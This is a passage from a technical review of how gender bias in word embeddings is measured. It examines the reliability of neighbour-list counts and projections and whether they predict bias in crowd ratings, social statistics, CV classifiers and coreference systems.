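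| Base pair and its capitalised form | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Profession and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession and its capitalised form | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession and its form in capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Result and known gender of animals | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Result and stereotyped gender of traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Neighbour counts were the most sensitive to the base pair. Each count uses 100 neighbours of a profession, and these are similar to one another, so a new base pair tends to shift many of their labels in the same direction instead of producing errors that cancel out.

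The other measures were not robust either. "Surgeon" leans male on RIPA when the base pair is "she" and "he", but female when it is "woman" and "man". The changes were not limited to words with scores near zero. When Zhang and colleagues changed the base pair, 66% to 71% of the scores moved by more than one standard deviation, depending on the measure. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the RIPA lean of 91 of the 320 professions.

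Neighbour counts did best on word forms. With "she" and "he", the projection classes "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female, although a stereotype about surgeons should apply to both forms. The counts agreed more often, probably because "surgeon" and "surgeons" share many neighbours, but a kappa of 0.56 for plurals still indicates considerable disagreement.

The animal test has known answers, with 13 female terms such as "hen" and "lioness" and 13 male terms such as "rooster" and "bull". Because the two groups are the same size, a kappa of 0.15 means that the neighbour counts got only about 15 of the 26 right. The projection got about 18 right on average, and 20 with "she" and "he". The test puts neighbour counts at some disadvantage, since they measure the gender lean of a word's surroundings, which are nearly the same for both sexes of an animal. The closest words to both "hen" and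 "rooster", for example, are likely to be about poultry. Professions may have the same problem, with the count reflecting the field more than the job.

The traits come from a 1974 psychological questionnaire, which lists qualities then considered desirable in women, such as "compassionate", or in men, such as "assertive". Including related forms, there were 58 words. No measure did much better than chance on average, though the pair "mother" and "father" reached about 0.45 on all three. With "woman" and "man", the neighbour count classified "compassionate" as male and "compassionately" as female. The experiment cannot show whether these poor results arise because the measures are poor at detecting stereotypes about character or because news text does not contain these particular ones.

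Zhang and colleagues also compared the measures with each other. The projection and RIPA agreed with a kappa of 0.83, but the neighbour count agreed with them at only 0.48 and 0.49. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between neighbour counts and projections. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a correlation depends heavily on words that lean strongly towards one gender, on which the measures mostly agree, while kappa gives just as much weight to a profession that is barely on one side of zero.

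Du and colleagues also report that their 23 base pairs were generally consistent, with a score (Cronbach's alpha) above the usual threshold of 0.7. That sounds incompatible with a kappa of 0.29. But alpha describes the average over all the pairs and rises with their number. For 23 pairs whose scores vary equally, an average correlation of r between pairs gives

α = 23r / (1 + 22r),

which reaches 0.7 when r is only 0.09. The average over many base pairs can therefore be fairly steady even if any two of them often disagree. This is a good reason not to rely on "she" and "he" alone.

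### The choice of k and the vocabulary

Neighbour lists have no agreed length. Wendlandt and colleagues use 10 neighbours to measure stability, and Zhang and colleagues use 100 to measure bias.

Longer lists are not reliably more stable. For GloVe, Wendlandt and colleagues found about the same overlap with ten neighbours as with 100. For word2vec, longer lists overlapped more for the rarer words, while for common words the shortest and longest lists overlapped most. In *Consistent Alignment of Word Embedding Models* (2017), Şahin, Caceres and colleagues retrained an embedding on Wikipedia and found that short lists had a higher average overlap but much more variation, and that the overlap settled at a low level as the lists grew. Choosing only the most frequent words helped a little.

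A larger k also makes counts less sensitive to the replacement of a single neighbour. One replacement can change the male share by ten percentage points with ten neighbours, but by only one point with 100. However, the 100th neighbour may have little to do with the target. It is therefore sensible to compute the share for several values of k and check whether the conclusion changes.

The same k also takes in more distant words when the vocabulary is smaller. Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 neighbours from 26,145 gender-neutral words, whereas Kumar and colleagues worked with an embedding of 322,636 words. If the smaller vocabulary were a random sample of the larger, its 100 nearest words would reach about as far as the 1,200 nearest in the full one. Removing rare words eliminates many unstable neighbours, but more distant words take their place. A neighbour share is hard to interpret unless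 the researchers state both k and the vocabulary.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train the embedding several times, average each pair's cosine over the runs, and rank the neighbours by the average. Averaging is possible because rotation does not affect cosines. Small corpora need little computation for this. Du and colleagues needed about 500 hours of processor time for their embeddings, or under three hours for each of the 192 in the main experiment. Repeated training is harder when the corpus is large. Hellrich and Hahn report that a single pass through the recent English fiction took five days with eight processes running in parallel.

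One can also average the vectors themselves, after rotating the separate runs to align them. Rettenmeier proposes this after training more than 10,000 word2vec, GloVe and fastText models on Wikipedia in seven languages. In a 2020 competition on detecting changes in word meaning, the method's best entry placed seventh on one task and sixth on the other, among 34 teams. This suggests that averaging does not destroy useful information, though it is only indirect evidence about neighbour lists.

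If the question is about the people who wrote the texts, the runs should also use different samples of documents. Antoniak and Mimno report that averaging over bootstrap samples gave stable results in every case they tested, and they recommend it especially for small corpora.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) introduces GloVe-V, which estimates the standard error of a cosine between GloVe vectors without repeated training, so it needs less computation than the bootstrap. The two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. If many documents use a rare word in the same way, every bootstrap sample gives it similar contexts, so the bootstrap error is small even though the model may fit the word's few occurrences badly. If a common word is concentrated in a few documents, the bootstrap error can be large while the GloVe-V error is small. A study of rare job titles would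 ideally report both.

Another option is to choose a more stable program. Wendlandt and colleagues recommend GloVe, and Hellrich and Hahn think a method like PPMI is better in principle, although it did worse than word2vec on word similarity in their trials. But a stable program isn't necessarily accurate, and GloVe's gender scores depended more on word frequency than the other programs' scores did. Averaging removes random errors but keeps any that recur in every run, including those from hubs and frequency. Training on shuffled text would give a baseline for these recurring errors. If 60% of the neighbours of "nurse" lean female in the real corpus and 55% do in the shuffled one, only five percentage points are left to explain.

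Whatever the method, a published list should show how stable it is. An easy way is to print beside each neighbour the number of runs in which it appeared. If "housekeeper" appears in all ten runs, that is a finding, but three runs out of ten are probably too few to count as one.

There are many corrections for hubs, and free software for several of them. One that Nielsen and colleagues list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, was developed for matching words between languages. Within a single embedding it replaces the cosine with

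2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where r is a word's average cosine with its own k nearest neighbours. Words in crowded regions have a high r and lose ground. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.50 with "woman" and 0.48 with "midwife", and r is 0.60 for "woman" and 0.45 for "midwife". Leaving out r for "nurse", which is the same in both cases, the scores are 0.40 and 0.51, so "midwife" moves ahead.

The evidence for these corrections comes from tasks such as classification and music recommendation, where hubs cause recognisable mistakes. In a test for gender bias, a correction could push "woman" down the list for "nurse" only because "woman" has many close neighbours, and a reader might mistake that for successful debiasing. Anyone who corrects for hubs should therefore correct both the original and the debiased embedding.

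## Whether the measures match people, statistics and applied systems

A measure can give consistent results and still miss the bias that matters, so researchers need to compare it with something outside the embedding. They have used people's judgements, statistics about women and men, and the behaviour of software that uses the vectors. Most of these comparisons involve projections or WEAT, so the evidence on neighbour lists is thin and often indirect.

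### Crowd ratings

For each occupation on their list, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten American crowd workers whether it was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own views because people agree more about stereotypes and may find them easier to discuss. The rank correlation between these ratings and the occupations' projections onto the axis from "she" to "he" was 0.51.

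A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. Its square is 0.26, so the projection accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since ten answers per occupation give only a coarse scale.

Projections did better on another test. Crowd workers suggested words they associate with gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football", and the researchers kept the 50 most common suggestions for each gender. Projections based on "she" and "he" sorted 89% of these words correctly, compared with 91% for "daughter" and "son" and 75% for "female" and "male". The suggested words reflect the stereotypes that come to mind first, whereas the list of occupations includes many jobs with a weak stereotype or none. Projections seem to work well for strong stereotypes but much less well for ranking ordinary occupations.

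Nobody seems to have asked people to rate neighbour lists, or compared neighbour counts with such ratings. Zhang and colleagues came close when they compared neighbour counts with a 1974 questionnaire on character traits, but the counts matched it little better than chance. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that groups first names by their vectors and finds words associated with each group. Crowd workers judged whether these associations were offensive and whether they matched society's biases. But the program starts from groups of names, so its output is not the neighbour list of a word like "nurse".

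The published correlations do not show how well neighbour counts would do. In the same Google News vectors, Gonen and Goldberg found a correlation of 0.747 between a profession's projection and the gender balance of its neighbours. If projections have a correlation of r₁ with the ratings and r₂ with the counts, the correlation between counts and ratings can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

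Projections correlate at 0.51 with people's ratings and at 0.747 with neighbour counts, so the correlation between neighbour counts and ratings could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.95. Neighbour counts could therefore match people's judgements much better than projections do, or not at all. This would be easy to test because the ratings already exist. The comparison would be most useful after hard debiasing, when every neutral word has a projection of zero and only its neighbours could still reflect the stereotype.

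### Gender gaps in countries and US states

If an embedding records how a society treats women and men, its gender associations should vary with that society's statistics on gender gaps. Friedman and colleagues, in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, tested this on English-language tweets from 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The tweets and most of the statistics are from 2018.

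They trained a separate word2vec embedding for each place, on anything from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of ten million. In each one they computed the average projection of themed word sets, such as words about government or threats, on a line between the average male and average female vectors. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in a gender statistic that these averages account for. These are some of the strongest results:

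| Word set | Statistic | R² | Where the words lean more female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Political empowerment, countries | 0.28 | smaller gender gap |
| Workplace | Professional and technical workers, countries | 0.27 | smaller gender gap |
| Crime | State legislators, US | 0.42 | fewer women |
| Threat | Pay, US | 0.51 | larger pay gap |

The random word sets did far worse, so some of this is probably real, but the figures are likely to be too high. Before each calculation, the program picked the words from a set that fitted best in a fifth of the places, then computed R² on all the places, including that fifth. The researchers also compared four training programs on three of the US results and used the highest-scoring one for everything else. For threat words and pay, that program reached 0.61 when it picked words using every region, while the others reached 0.30 to 0.38.

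Government words may be closer to female words where women hold office simply because people there tweet about female ministers, in which case the embedding would reflect who holds office rather than a stereotype. The link between threat words and pay has no such obvious explanation. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men in some cultures assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but they did not test this. The study used only projections and similar comparisons with male and female words, so it does not show whether neighbour lists follow social statistics.

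### The argument about CVs

Gonen and Goldberg see the main danger in software such as a classifier that learns to sort CVs from a company's past decisions, rather than in the closeness of "nurse" to "she". If the company favoured men, the classifier might learn that "receptionist" counts against an applicant, even if the developers remove every explicit mention of gender. If "hairdresser" has a similar vector, the classifier may mark that down too, even if the word never appeared in the training data. Hard debiasing would not prevent this, because it leaves most similarities between neutral words in place.

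For this to happen, CVs must contain cues to gender besides the explicit ones, the classifier must use them, and the embedding must help it generalise from one cue to another. Gonen and Goldberg tested only the last condition. Their classifier still predicted words' gender labels with 89% accuracy after hard debiasing, but they had trained it to predict gender. They did not train a CV classifier, which would use gender only as far as it helped to reproduce past decisions.

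Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) come closer in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. They trained a neural network on nearly 400,000 online biographies to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men whom the network classified correctly, then averaged the size of the gap across occupations. They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

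| Input | Accuracy on occupations | Gap between women and men | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gender words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Deleting words like "she" and "Mr" removed less than a quarter of the gap, which supports the claim that other cues matter. But some of the remaining gap is noise. For several occupations, the test set has about 40 or fewer people of the rarer gender, so even a fair classifier would show gaps.

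The 68% accuracy on gender is weaker evidence than it looks. Always guessing the more common gender would be right for 54% of the biographies, and guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right for 63%. The network is meant to represent occupations, so most of its remaining information about gender may come from occupation.

Hard debiasing made the gap larger because it removes noise and keeps the signal from "he" and "she", which is not the reason that Gonen and Goldberg give. The noise comes from the neutral words, about 95% of the words in a biography, whose small gender components add up and partly hide the signal. Strong debiasing also removes the gender direction from the gender-specific words and gives both words of a pair the same vector, so the signal disappears too.

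Each neutral word has exactly the same vector under hard and strong debiasing, so any count of its neutral neighbours is also the same. Yet the gap was 0.119 with one method and 0.069 with the other.

Names are another cue that a developer might leave in a CV. *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports that when k-means sorted the vectors of people's full names into twelve clusters, two consisted mostly of female names and one mostly of male names. A classifier could therefore get some information about gender even from a name that was not in its training data.

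### Pronouns and occupations

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. WinoBias, a test set that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the same sentences with the pronoun's gender swapped. The pronoun refers to the physician either way, but a system that relies on stereotypes will do better with "he". The measure of bias is the gap between the system's F1 scores on sentences that fit the stereotype and on sentences that go against it. F1 combines the share of true links that a system finds with the share of its links that are true.

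Kumar and colleagues report these results for the harder WinoBias sentences, in which grammar gives no clue to the answer:

| Embedding | Stereotype-consistent | Stereotype-defying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GP-GloVe | 70.9 | 52.1 | 18.8 |
| Hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| RAN-Debias | 61.4 | 61.8 | 0.4 |

RAN-Debias nearly closed the gap by losing 14.8 points on the first kind of sentence and gaining 15.8 on the second. The average barely changed, from 61.1 to 61.6. A system that stops using stereotypes should lose points where they used to give it the right answer, so the loss is not a sign of damage.

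RAN-Debias also had the best score on GIPE, the neighbour measure from the same paper, so this looks like good evidence that better neighbourhoods make fairer systems. But the result has not held up well. These are the gaps from three sets of experiments on the harder sentences:

| Embedding | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 15.7 | 19.7 | 7.4 |
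| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 | – |
| RAN-Debias | 0.4 | – | 19.6 |

Kumar and colleagues copied the figures for GloVe, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), the paper that introduced GN-GloVe. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) uses the same copied figures, and its results for its own method give a gap of about 2 points. Both papers therefore compare a new training run with older runs by other researchers. When Wang and colleagues trained the same type of coreference system with each embedding themselves, the ranking of hard debiasing and GN-GloVe reversed. On the easier sentences, where grammar helps, the ranking returned to the original order, with a gap of 2.3 for hard debiasing and 6.9 for GN-GloVe.

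Chance could explain much of this. The harder test has 396 sentences of each kind. If one treats F1 as a simple percentage of correct answers, sampling error alone gives each gap a standard error of about 3.5 points, and differences between training runs add to that. A five-point lead from one run is not enough to rank the methods. A fall from 30.2 to 0.4 is far too large to be sampling error, but it may still depend on the system.

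Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested four debiasing methods on a newer coreference system that combines static vectors with vectors from ELMo, a language model. Dawkins debiased only the static vectors, and RAN-Debias had the largest gap of the four methods. The system may have recovered the stereotypes from ELMo, but hard debiasing did much better with the same ELMo vectors.

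Wang and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether neighbourhoods matter, because they measured clustering and coreference on the same embeddings. The clustering figures are for the 1,000 most biased words, where 50% is chance:

| Embedding | Clusters that match gender | Gap, harder sentences | Gap, easier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GP-GloVe | 100% | 20.0 | 8.6 |
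| GN-GloVe | 100% | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong debiasing | 62.1% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 7.7 | 0.9 |

On the harder sentences, GN-GloVe more than halved the gap even though its words still clustered perfectly by gender. Strong debiasing had about half the gap of hard debiasing, although their clusters were identical. A fairer system therefore did not require a better neighbourhood. The easier sentences fit the neighbourhood claim better, since the three embeddings with weak clusters had the three smallest gaps. But all three also remove the gender direction, which could be the real cause.

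Neighbours might matter little here because WinoBias tests whether a system links "he" or "she" to an occupation. That link depends mainly on how the occupation's vector relates to the pronouns. Whether "nurse" is close to "receptionist" does not directly affect it.

### Stereotypes without gendered words

Dawkins built a test in which neighbours should matter more. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", no word is explicitly gendered, but "nurse" and "beautiful" both have female associations. A biased system should therefore do better on this sentence than on the same sentence with the occupations swapped. The test has 4,096 sentences of each kind.

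Dawkins also measured how much closer the adjectives were to stereotypically female occupations than to male ones in each embedding. This difference measures indirect bias, so it ought to predict the gap. For GN-GloVe, Dawkins left out the part of the vectors reserved for gender.

| Embedding | Link between adjectives and occupations | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.064 | 17.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.047 | 14.3 |
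| GN-GloVe | 0.066 | 18.3 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 10.2 |
| INLP | 0.017 | 22.4 |

The first four rows are in the expected order. INLP, which removes gender information until a linear classifier can no longer detect it, is the exception, with the weakest link and the largest gap. Dawkins concludes that methods aimed at indirect bias do no better than the others. INLP's result supports that conclusion, but RAN-Debias had the smallest gap in this comparison.

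All of the test's adjectives are stereotypically female, and "they" always refers to the second person mentioned, so a system that preferred "nurse" to "doctor" whatever the adjective would show the same kind of gap. Adding sentences with neutral or stereotypically male adjectives would show whether the gap depends on the adjective.

Changing the coreference system's training data often had a larger effect than changing the embedding. When Dawkins added gender-swapped copies of the training texts and kept the ordinary GloVe vectors, the gap fell from 29.0 to 8.0 on WinoBias and from 17.4 to 6.4 on the new test. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that the same change removed nearly all of the WinoBias gap in a system using ELMo. But with hard-debiased embeddings, adding the swapped texts raised the gap on the new test from 14.3 to 27.0. This increase is hard to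 explain, which is another reason to want several training runs.

### WEAT and application bias

All of these comparisons involve only a few embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of models. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less stereotyped, either by removing sentences from the corpus or by moving the vectors directly. They then computed WEAT effect sizes and measured how much the precision and recall of coreference and hate speech systems differed between groups.

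They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Coreference with word2vec came closest, with a moderate positive correlation, probably because WinoBias and WEAT both use words for careers. Coreference with fastText showed no correlation. In English hate speech detection, a lower WEAT score went with a smaller gap in recall when they moved the vectors, but with a larger gap when they changed the corpus. In Spanish, they found no positive correlations for gender.

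The study evaluated three English WEAT tests, on careers, mathematics and science, and some new Spanish ones. It did not evaluate projections, RIPA or neighbour counts, so its title is broader than its evidence. WEAT's effect size may be part of the problem, because it stays the same if debiasing shrinks every association by the same factor.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe because they expected both methods to lower WEAT scores without making applications fairer. They expected this because the methods barely change a word's neighbours. The WinoBias results contradict this expectation, since both methods reduced the gap in every experiment that included them. The biographies experiment supports it for hard debiasing. A method's effect therefore depends on the task and cannot be predicted from neighbours alone.

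### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on this question mostly concerns language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found weak or negligible correlations between bias inside a model and bias in its decisions after further training on a task. Others found stronger correlations when the model received instructions in a prompt or wrote summaries.

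Many papers still do not check whether a lower bias score leads to fairer results in applied tasks. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, cut a score for BERT's preference between "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08 by training the model further on gender-balanced text. They tested whether it still performed well on other tasks, but not whether it treated women and men more equally in them.

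Nobody seems to have tested in the past two years whether neighbour counts in a static embedding predict bias in an application. The closest recent work is on recruitment software that turns each CV and job advertisement into a vector and recommends the nearest ones, so its output is itself a neighbour list. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six such models on 99,000 biographies. The audit scored each model by the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within an occupation, where a lower score means more bias. Further training a model to imitate another model lowered the score from 0.78 to about 0.60, while another kind of further training made no significant difference.

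The score does not compare men's similarity to women with their similarity to other men, so it falls if training moves all biographies further apart, even when gender plays no part. Yadav found that the difference was unstable, and sometimes reversed, after subtracting the average vector or removing the main directions of variation. Tests on stereotyped sentences gave some independent support for the finding, but only in certain categories.

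The audit also does not test the recommendations themselves. A more direct test would be to change only the gender in a set of CVs and count how many enter or leave the ten nearest to a job advertisement.
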